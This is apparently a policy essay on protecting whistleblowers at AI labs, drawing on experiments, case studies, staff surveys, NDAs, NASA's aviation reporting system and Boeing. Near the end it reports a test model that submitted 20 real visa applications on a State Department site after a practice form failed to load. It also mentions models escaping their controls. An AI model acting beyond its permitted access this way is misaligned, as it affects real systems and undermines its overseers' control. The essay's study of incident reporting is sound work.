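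The more productive employees show fairly clearly how fear of retaliation affects reporting. Employers almost never dismissed them if they kept quiet, so they didn't need protection to keep their jobs. If they reported without protection, employers dismissed 30% of them, even though replacing them lost the employer money. Compared with protection for every report, the threat of dismissal reduced their true reports by 28% (from 89% to 64%) and their false ones by 63% (from 38% to 14%).

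When proof was required, the more productive employees were 16 times as likely to report a guilty employer as an innocent one, compared with about 5 times under the threat of retaliation. The higher ratio is close to that in the earlier example, where filing was easy and the regulator punished lies, although here liars lost only the chance of protection.

However, the employees in this experiment always knew the truth, and investigations were instant and infallible. Outside the laboratory, a proof requirement would leave people who made honest mistakes unprotected, and even someone who is right may wait years for proof. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a German geriatric nurse who was dismissed after truthfully reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled that she was protected. Mechtenberg and colleagues do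 not recommend the proof requirement as a policy.

The game probably inflated the number of false reports, because lying carried no penalty and didn't harm the employee's reputation, and because prosecutors couldn't ask for evidence before deciding whether to investigate.

The researchers also made replacements no more productive than the weaker employees, so that employers had less reason to dismiss them. Protection again increased both kinds of report, and the share of reports investigated fell from 94% to 65%. This time, misconduct by employers with less productive staff fell from 50% to 32%. Protection can therefore deter wrongdoing even when it brings more false reports, but the effect depended on the labour market.

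### Rewards and public approval

Money can also persuade people to report. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran an experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They formed "firms" of one manager and two employees, who first did joint tasks meant to build loyalty. The manager could then break the law to increase the firm's earnings at the expense of six "members of the public". Employees said in advance whether they would report this. Reporting cost the employee the equivalent of $2.50 and led to a fine for the manager.

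In half of the conditions, whistleblowers received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the misconduct harmed them, and whether the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| What the public knew and could do | Employees who would report, no reward | Employees who would report, with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, could not send faces | 19% | 59% |
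| Unaware of the harm, could send faces | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of the harm, could not send faces | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm, could send faces | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four situations. The researchers speculate that money may have displaced a moral motive in the fourth. Public judgement discouraged reporting when the public didn't know about the harm, presumably because employees expected disapproval. When the public did know, judgement increased reporting only if there was also a reward. With about 26 employees in each condition, the differences between individual conditions are uncertain.

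A worrying test result inside an AI lab resembles the hidden harm, since outsiders may not understand why anyone is complaining. That is some reason to let employees report without being publicly identified. The experiment can't show whether rewards encourage employees to lie, because they could report only managers who had broken the law. It also provides little evidence about deterrence, since only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law.

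Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared rewards for reporting with fines for failing to report. According to Butler and colleagues' summary, even modest rewards made people more likely to report. But Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* found that offering money could also reduce reporting. In this field experiment, employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education could report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Money could discourage them when they had reason to think that absent colleagues would be punished, which Fiorin attributes to a moral aversion to profiting from harm to others. Rewards that benefit someone else might avoid this problem. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that such "prosocial" rewards made people more likely to blow the whistle and motivated them at least as much as cash did.

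### Hiding real complaints among random ones

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a way to protect garment workers in Bangladesh who report their supervisors. They interviewed 2,245 workers by phone, about four in five of them women, at two plants of one large clothing manufacturer. Interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

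The researchers randomly assigned workers to different forms of the interview. In the ordinary form, the interviewer recorded each answer as given. In the other, called "hard garbling", the system kept every "yes" but changed about 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand. A worker whose supervisor saw a "yes" could say that the system had changed the answer. This applies Chassang and Padró i Miquel's idea that an authority can protect reporters by making its information less revealing.

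In an older method, respondents roll a die in private and say "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth is. But frightened people often say "no" even on those numbers, which makes the remaining "yes" answers more incriminating. With hard garbling, nobody can refuse to provide cover for the others, but workers have to trust the people running the system.

In the ordinary interviews, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Garbling raised these rates by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points, after correcting for the complaints it added at random. Reports of physical and sexual harassment almost quadrupled.

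To see how the researchers recover the true rate, suppose that 1,000 workers take the garbled survey and 80 of them answer "yes". The system also changes 20% of the other 920 answers, which is 184, so it records 264 complaints. If *r* is the share of workers who really answered "yes", then:

recorded share = *r* + 0.2 × (1 − *r*)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

*r* = (recorded share − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = (0.264 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.08

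The firm learns that 8% of workers complained, but not which ones. Only 80 of the 264 recorded complaints are real, so a supervisor who sees a recorded complaint can be only 30% confident that the worker made it, rather than certain, as in an ordinary survey.

The 184 is an average. If the system changes each "no" independently, chance typically moves the estimate by about 15 workers in either direction. The researchers reduced this error by selecting two in every ten answers in advance and recording those as "yes" whatever the worker said. In the example, that cuts the typical error to about four workers. But it also protects workers less, because if a team of ten has exactly two preset complaints and three appear in the records, at least one person really complained.

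The method works poorly for small groups even without preset answers. In a 12-person team at an AI lab, the system will record an average of 2.4 complaints if nobody complains and 3.2 if one person does. Chance alone typically changes the count by more than one, so the lab couldn't tell whether one person had really complained. The method is better suited to asking a thousand employees whether managers suppress safety concerns than to finding the one engineer who saw a dangerous test.

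The researchers also tried friendly conversation before the questions and, separately, leaving out the names of the worker's team and supervisor. Neither had a significant effect overall. Workers in every version had already been promised confidentiality, which evidently didn't reassure many of them.

About 9% of workers got at least one comprehension question wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers as having answered "no", the increases were smaller but still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Workers in the garbled version were no more likely to complain in answer to a later question without garbling. This suggests that they were responding to the specific protection rather than simply to being told that the system was safe, although the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect from the reassuring script. They propose testing a version with the same script in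 which the system adds only one complaint per hundred answers.

The survey also found much more sexual harassment than the firm's internal channels would have detected. The researchers estimate from the ordinary interviews that those channels would have picked up harassment of 1.9% of workers, whereas the rate from the garbled interviews was 7.7%.

Boudreau and colleagues also conclude that victims are often isolated. In teams with at least one reported victim of sexual harassment, the chance of a second was 8%. They warn that an organisation that waits for two complaints could miss most cases. But the calculation used only about seven workers per team, while the average team had 53. If 7.7% of workers were victims, an average team would have about four. The warning therefore applies when few people are asked or willing to speak, but the calculation doesn't show that most victims were the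 only one in their team.

The researchers assumed that nobody would invent a complaint, which was reasonable because the firm's managers saw only overall results and no supervisor faced punishment. Workers with enough schooling to become supervisors might have gained from discrediting a supervisor, but garbling did not consistently affect them more than others. If individual complaints had consequences, people would have more reason to lie. And because 184 of the 264 complaints in the example are random, a complaint could justify sending a supervisor on a training course, but hardly dismissal.

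### Small stakes and certain knowledge

The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so they can be fairly confident that protection, rewards or garbling caused the differences they saw. The experiments are a much weaker guide to how large the effects would be at an AI lab. In Hamburg, keeping a job for one round was worth 40 points, or about €2.70 if that round counted towards the final payment. An AI engineer who was fired could lose far more. Higher stakes make retaliation more frightening but can also make lying more profitable, so nobody can simply scale the results up.

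The garment workers had real jobs to lose, so their increased willingness to report is more persuasive. But they were describing what had happened to them, and the students in Hamburg and Santa Barbara knew for certain whether their employer had broken a rule. None of them had to decide whether an odd test result meant that a model was dangerous, so we can learn a lot about lying from these experiments but very little about honest mistakes.

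Researchers could study such mistakes by changing the Hamburg game to give employees a clue that is right only 70% of the time. They could then compare a rule that punishes every incorrect report with one that punishes an incorrect report only if the employee ignored the clue. That would measure how many true warnings the reasonable belief standard saves, and how many more false ones the prosecutor would have to check.

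## Case studies and surveys of people who reported

Unlike the experiments, case studies can cover people who risked their careers by reporting. But researchers can only study cases that became known, and these differ from the rest in ways that affect almost every result.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* to advise governments that might set up such an office. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

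For each case they spent between 90 minutes and three hours on interviews, news reports and academic sources, which they used to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, and how and why the person reported it. They preferred to leave a field blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges. The range for retaliation, for example, is 57% to 67% because 17 people certainly suffered it and three cases are unclear.

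The typical whistleblower among the 30 was a well-educated person in their forties at an organisation with more than 10,000 employees. Either 27 or 28 were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. At least 26 (87%) had a moral motive, at least ten also had a grudge, and eight had some hope of money. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. Only four (13%) sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it.

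The most common forms of retaliation were harassment (27% to 37% of the sample) and unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). Four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, though it helped those of 17% to 30%. Brockovich, who challenged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million and became a well-known clean-water activist.

### What fame does to the figures

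Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded. Sampling only well-known cases can exaggerate how often employees report externally and how often they suffer retaliation. Suppose 100 employees report a danger to their managers. In 80 cases, the managers fix it and punish nobody. The other 20 employees go to a regulator or a newspaper, and their employers retaliate against 12 of them. Someone who samples from press coverage will find only those 20 cases and conclude that everybody reports externally and 60% suffer retaliation, when the true figures are 20% and 12%.

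The figure could also understate retaliation, because people whose reports failed may have fared worse than those who were vindicated, and they rarely appear on lists of notable whistleblowers. Even a representative sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The figure for anonymity is almost certainly too low, because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders, looked specifically for anonymous cases. Its *Anonymous Sources* describes 16 disclosures about AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. This sample leans towards anonymity, because AIWI took the cases from press reports, in which unnamed sources are normal. Some of the sources were also government officials who had never worked at a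 lab.

Beri and Baker's share of insiders is probably too high. "Whistleblower" usually means an insider, so a list of whistleblowers will omit most of the customers, researchers and campaigners who raised concerns. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also takes tips from outsiders, found that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders. Beri and Baker consider that figure compatible with their own result, but it implies a much larger share of outsiders.

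The result on motives needs the most caution. Beri and Baker recorded a moral motive in 26 cases, marked the other four as unclear, and marked none as lacking a moral motive. They compared several accounts of each case and considered what each person stood to gain, which should have caught some flattering stories. Still, groups that support whistleblowers tend to publicise people they admire, and almost anyone who exposes a fraud can give a moral reason for it.

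I would put more weight on the grudges, which people have less reason to advertise.

At least ten of the 30 had a grievance, and the wrongdoing they reported was real. A regulator who dismissed every report from a disgruntled employee would have missed at least a third of these cases. But the sample contains no false reports, so it can't show how often disgruntled employees make them.

### Drug companies and drawn-out reporting

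Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied people who had sued drug makers on the US government's behalf. In these *qui tam* suits, the person who sues receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. According to HealthDay's *For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often Follows*, the researchers interviewed 26 informants from 17 cases.

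Although all of them could hope for a large payment, the motives they cited most were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Medicare Compliance & Reimbursement's *Why Pharma Whistleblowers Are A Harried Lot* puts the share who came under pressure from their company at 82%. (That figure must leave out some of the 26, since no whole number of them makes 82%.)

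The researchers also included only lawsuits that the Justice Department had taken up and that had recovered money, and they warned that other whistleblowers may have had worse experiences, as Bankhead (2010) reports. They added that people may have misremembered events or given answers that made them look good. The same bias could have led both studies to find mostly moral motives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

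The two studies agree more convincingly about hardship. Emery (2010) reports in *Money not major incentive for whistle-blowers* that the researchers worried the strain could discourage others with genuine evidence of fraud.

In *Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) followed the "journeys" of UK whistleblowers and found that people turn to more independent and more external recipients with each step. Beri and Baker see the same pattern in their own cases. Consistent with this pattern, three quarters of SEC award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally, according to the SEC's 2021 report, cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*. Four of the six named AI and technology whistleblowers in AIWI's collection did the same.

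This sequence affects both the credibility of a report and the reporter's safety. By the time an engineer goes to a regulator, they have often emailed managers about the problem. The regulator can check the engineer's account against those dated emails. But the managers who received them can easily guess who went to the regulator, even if the regulator never reveals a name.

### What staff of AI companies say

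Karl Koch, founder of AIWI and co-author of *AI Whistleblowing Law*, described the results of an anonymous staff survey in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI sent people at each company a separate link through its contacts and also publicly called for responses.

Of those who answered, 55% did not know about the whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. The vast majority had received no training on it. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether a risk was serious, and around 90% knew of no organisation that supports whistleblowers. Nobody was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

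The evidence on retaliation consists of employees' comments, with no percentages. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) report in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that one employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A third thought that an anonymous leak to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

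One staff member told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable to ask about whistleblowing procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on those procedures.

Koch gave these percentages without saying how many people answered. He mentioned consulting 170 governance researchers and some insiders, but that was a separate exercise. The number of respondents matters a lot for a result such as "nobody was confident", because ten randomly chosen employees could plausibly all give the same answer even if a quarter of all staff disagreed. The respondents were also volunteers, and people with a concern are more likely to volunteer. AIWI has an interest in the results because it campaigns for stronger protections.

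The survey is therefore good evidence that some employees don't know about or don't trust their reporting channels, but it doesn't reliably show how many. The answers also predate newer whistleblower policies at Anthropic and OpenAI, reported by The Information, so awareness may have improved.

AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents need not name their employer. To exclude impostors, AIWI asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, and looks for contradictory responses. AIWI says it also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, but promises "no metadata collection" on the same web page, a contradiction that cautious employees might notice. In any survey of frightened employees, each check on who they are gives them another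 reason not to answer.

### Agreements that deter without binding

Employees may stay quiet because they wrongly believe that a contract forbids them to report. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists at six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive non-disclosure agreements can deter people from reporting. They explained that courts will probably not enforce very broad agreements, but that the employees who signed them may not know this.

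GAO's evidence for this deterrent effect is the opinion of experienced people. GAO did not measure how many employees had kept quiet, although *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) presents the effect as something GAO found.

Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, gave GAO more direct evidence. They said some people had refused to cooperate with the agency, or had limited what they told it, because of a non-disclosure agreement. Some agreements also require the signer to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. People bound by these agreements sometimes helped the FTC only after alerting the company under investigation, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

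An employee can ask a lawyer what an agreement really forbids, but two of the specialists said that legal fees deter people too. An honest engineer without a lawyer may therefore obey an unenforceable clause. Such clauses silence people according to how much they know about contract law, which has nothing to do with whether their reports are true.

### Which costs weigh most

Beri and Baker also recorded what might have discouraged each of their 30 whistleblowers from reporting.

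| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

If we exclude the unclear cases, fear of retaliation was present in 72%, doubt that anyone would act in 71%, and negative social consequences in 67%. With so few cases, these percentages are effectively equal. They don't support Ganz and Koch's claim that the expectation of inaction is the main deterrent, but they suggest it is among the top three.

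Legal consequences might look unimportant, at 29% of the clear cases, but the table leaves out anyone who feared them enough to stay silent.

Blacklisting may be a worse form of retaliation than dismissal. One of the specialists told GAO that some whistleblowers expect trouble at their own workplace, but that blacklisting harms them more because it keeps them from finding another job in their field. AI researchers have reason to worry about this because so few companies do frontier work.

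Doubt about one's own judgement is an obstacle to reporting in the AI survey but hardly appears in the older cases. At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, whereas about half of the AI respondents lacked confidence that they could tell a serious risk from a minor one. Part of the contrast comes from the sampling, since people who were unsure and kept quiet never became famous, but a falsified invoice is also easier to recognise than a dangerous model.

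### Advice, anonymity and staff

This doubt is the best argument for offering people advice before they file. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office could include a body that helps people judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe a company broke the rules. AIWI already runs a smaller service called Third Opinion. An insider sends a question through an anonymous online tool, and AIWI helps find independent experts who can answer it. The insider doesn't have to name their employer or share confidential information.

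Good advice could both prevent mistaken reports and encourage sound ones, which neither retaliation nor a fine for errors can do. But an expert who can't see the test log can answer only general questions. An official body that could lawfully see confidential evidence would be more useful if employees trusted it. None of these studies measured whether advice improves reports.

The argument for anonymous reporting rests more on common sense than on the 30 cases, in which few people sought anonymity. Beri and Baker recommend that the office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. They also point out that some whistleblowers may be safer if they go public, because everyone can then see whether the employer punishes them.

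Anonymity can also conflict with legal protection. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that investigates many retaliation complaints, does not accept them anonymously because it must examine what the employer did to a particular person. Officials at the SEC and the tax authority told GAO that they generally consult whistleblowers before doing anything that would reveal their identity. An AI office could do the same, so that people could first report anonymously and decide later whether to give their names.

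Advice and anonymity will help little if nobody follows up the report. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year, and they want an AI office to have more staff relative to its workload. Kesselheim and colleagues also called for more resources for the Justice Department, according to HealthDay.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to punishment, because a company that expects to be punished whatever it does has little reason to obey the rules. They are right about the company's incentives, but somebody still has to read the false tips, which delays the response to true ones. Delay would be especially harmful in AI. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years, long enough that an AI company may have replaced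 the model involved several times.

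## Aviation: confidential reports in exchange for leniency

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles many reports on a small budget. It generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. A typical report describes a near miss, often in the words of the person who made the mistake.

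### How a report moves through the system

Anyone can file a report. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, flight attendants filed 1,302, air traffic controllers filed 266, and mechanics filed 260.

Reporters describe the event in their own words, online or on paper, and give their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. They look for urgent hazards, group reports about the same event, and choose which reports need a full analysis. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter. NASA then deletes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip to the reporter as a stamped receipt, and destroys the original report.

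A report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. Analysts can ask the reporter questions while they still have the name, and once NASA no longer holds the name, it can't be leaked from there. The FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out these terms and states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline.

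When a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever could fix it. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026, 13 of them about airports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. Reports that analysts have studied in full go into a public database.

An early case shows why it helps to collect reports in one place. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet and then gave him a heading. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before they told him it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

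NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the contract for processing ASRS reports at about $3 million a year. NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, or roughly $24 per report, and estimated that each takes half an hour to fill out. Processing costs this little partly because the analysts don't investigate whether the reports are true.

### Why the FAA gave the system to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, it had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

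The FAA set up its own reporting scheme in 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. People were also reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no enforcement powers, to act as an "honest broker". NASA began taking reports in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

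The FAA had already offered to waive punishment under its own scheme, so the increase suggests that an independent receiver matters in addition to leniency. But pilots' and controllers' organisations also started recommending the system to their members, which probably explains some of the increase.

Separate evidence that leniency matters comes from an FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. After about a year the FAA withdrew the immunity it had offered, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme.

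In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the leniency in ASRS too. At the time, one report protected everyone involved in an event. Bond said this protection had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that in about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed.

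They compromised by limiting leniency to people who could prove they had filed the report themselves and who had no previous violation. Supporters of the old terms had feared that people would stop reporting. Before the change, about 5,500 reports arrived each year. People now file about 18,900 a year directly with NASA, and airlines forward more. Air traffic has also grown, so the increase doesn't show that the change did no harm, but a fairly narrow form of leniency was evidently enough to keep the system going.

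### The exact bargain

The FAA makes reporters two promises. The first, which is also in federal regulations, is that it will not use a report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action. The second covers cases where the FAA learns about the violation some other way, for example from a controller. It may still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if all of these are true:

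- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action showing that the person lacks qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The promise of confidentiality also doesn't cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, without removing the reporter's name.

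People can file as many reports as they like without using up the waiver, because only a finding of violation starts the five-year period (AIN, *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 2007).

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, gives an example in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026). A controller told him to remain clear of restricted airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction, and he thought he was cleared to enter. He flew through a corner of the airspace and reported himself. No harm resulted, but the same confusion could kill someone on a busier day.

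The waiver makes staying silent riskier than reporting. Suppose a pilot has a 10% chance of being caught and a suspension would cost them $20,000. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $2,000, while filling in the form takes half an hour. If nobody could find out about the violation, the waiver would be worth nothing to the pilot, and their only reason to report would be concern for others. So this kind of leniency depends on the regulator having another way to detect violations.

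### Airline programmes, accident reports and retaliation law

Airlines also run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a committee with members from the FAA, the employer and usually the union reviews each report. If all the members agree to accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the reporter, and the committee works out how to fix the problem. If they reject it, the reporter could face enforcement.

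These programmes can fix local problems faster than a national database can, but the employer has a seat on the committee. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that worries about liability can distort a company's investigation, and that companies may suppress information that makes them look bad. NASA has an interest in this comparison because it runs the alternative, ASRS. Airlines forward 107,100 (85%) of the 126,000 reports that NASA expects each year, so most ASRS reports now start on an airline's form.

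An aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and the board investigates whether or not anyone confesses. The FAA therefore has less need to offer leniency in exchange for information about accidents than about other incidents.

None of these arrangements gives an employee a remedy against an employer who retaliates. A separate law passed in 2000, AIR21, protects employees of airlines and their contractors who report suspected safety violations. Congress explicitly extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2020. An employee has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and must show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An employee whose complaint was frivolous or in bad faith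 may have to pay at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, but there is no penalty for an honest mistake.

### What the reports can't show

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* carries a notice that NASA does not verify reports, so they can contain errors. For example, according to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Reporters may also play down their own part in a violation.

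These errors would be serious if the FAA punished people based on a report. They matter less when a report leads to an alert, because an airport manager alerted to a confusing runway marking can go and check it.

People also choose whether to file, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, but the totals can't show whether each flight became safer. The FAA advises against using the reports to infer trends. They do give a minimum number of events, according to a NASA statement quoted in doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Reporters described 34,404 cases of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, which is enough to establish that there was a problem.

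It is also unclear how many accidents ASRS has prevented, and NASA accepts that this can't be known. When NASA asked for public comments in 2025, it received 640, overwhelmingly in favour of the system, but many of the people who value it also benefit from its leniency. Cases like Las Vegas, where a report led to a change that somebody could check, are better evidence.

### Boeing and reports about management

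Leniency gives people a reason to report their own mistakes, but an employee who wants to report a manager has usually broken no rule, so there is no penalty to waive. Confidentiality may not protect that employee either. A report alleging that managers falsified inspection records could describe a crime, and NASA would then have to pass it on with the reporter's name.

Several Boeing employees have raised concerns of this kind, mainly with managers, the FAA, Congress and the press. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that builds the 737, told Congress in December 2019 that in 2018 he had urged the company to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing replied that no authority investigating the crashes had found that factory conditions contributed to them. Investigators had concentrated on the design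 of a flight control system. Pierson could be right about conditions in the factory even if he was wrong about their connection to the crashes.

John Barnett, a former quality manager at the South Carolina plant that builds the 787, said publicly in 2019 that workers under pressure had fitted substandard parts, and that a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems he tested had failed. A 2017 FAA review had supported part of his account, finding that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. The FAA ordered the company to correct this, and Boeing said it had done so. Boeing acknowledged that some oxygen bottles from a supplier had been faulty, but said it had removed them before they reached any aircraft.

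Barnett also filed a retaliation complaint under AIR21 in 2017. Boeing denied retaliating, and OSHA dismissed the complaint. He appealed, and was still giving evidence when he died in March 2024. The police concluded that he had killed himself.

In April 2024 a Boeing engineer, Sam Salehpour, told a Senate committee that workers had forced sections of the 787's body together in a way that could shorten the plane's life. He also said managers had threatened him for objecting. Boeing cited extensive fatigue tests and called his claims about the structure inaccurate. It also said it prohibited retaliation. The FAA opened an investigation.

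A panel of experts appointed by the FAA had reported on Boeing's safety culture that February. It found that a reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with the employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, but still left room for retaliation, especially through decisions about pay and furloughs. Boeing said it would review the findings and learn from them.

Reports inside Boeing do sometimes work. In the same year, an employee told a manager that colleagues had recorded a required test on the 787 as complete without doing it. Boeing informed the FAA and thanked the employee. Managers may have found this report easier to welcome than one about themselves because it accused other workers.

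An AI lab could therefore have an excellent near-miss system and still receive few reports about executives releasing a model that testers thought unsafe. People who know about such decisions need protection from their employer, and leniency from a regulator doesn't provide it.

### Could AI labs have something similar?

ASRS can hide an airline pilot among thousands of others, but only a few companies train frontier models. Even after an analyst removes the company's name, the size of the model or the type of test may identify the company, and few people there will have known about the event. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that reports should replace narrative with categories that each cover many cases. That would protect reporters better, but the narrative often explains why something went wrong.

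Other labs can sometimes learn from an incident report that leaves out identifying details. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an event that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Over several months it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Even without knowing whose model this was, another lab could learn to block a model's access to the live version of a website during tests.

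Aviation's leniency is harder to transfer to AI labs because AI engineers need no licence, so a regulator has no suspension to waive, and it can't waive a dismissal by their employer. It could offer leniency to the company instead. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports, and recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses.

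A reader of Accascina's article objected that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity after a run of incidents in which models had escaped their controls. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not the pilot reports anything, while an AI regulator relies mostly on what companies volunteer. I find the second objection stronger, because a company that expects nobody to discover an incident gains little from immunity. Inspections or a duty to preserve logs would make immunity more valuable to companies.

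The FAA's conditions would also need to change. A company that runs thousands of tests could use up a five-year waiver within weeks, so a limit might have to apply to repeated failures of the same kind. The exclusion for deliberate acts should stay. Otherwise, a company could knowingly take a risk and avoid the penalty by filing a report.

A mandatory reporting system can still protect reporters. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and non-punitive treatment of reporters.

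AI incidents also vary more than aviation ones. Pilots share a vocabulary of altitudes, runways and clearances, while an AI incident might involve a visa form, a stolen password or bad medical advice. Two of the public databases of AI incidents record different fields, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), and neither offers people any incentive to report. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that attempts to adapt existing processes to AI security reports are doomed to fail, partly because of unresolved questions about intellectual property and who owns a vulnerability. That seems too pessimistic about near misses in general. ASRS relies on expert analysts to sort free-form accounts into categories, and an AI body could start the same way if it could hire the experts.

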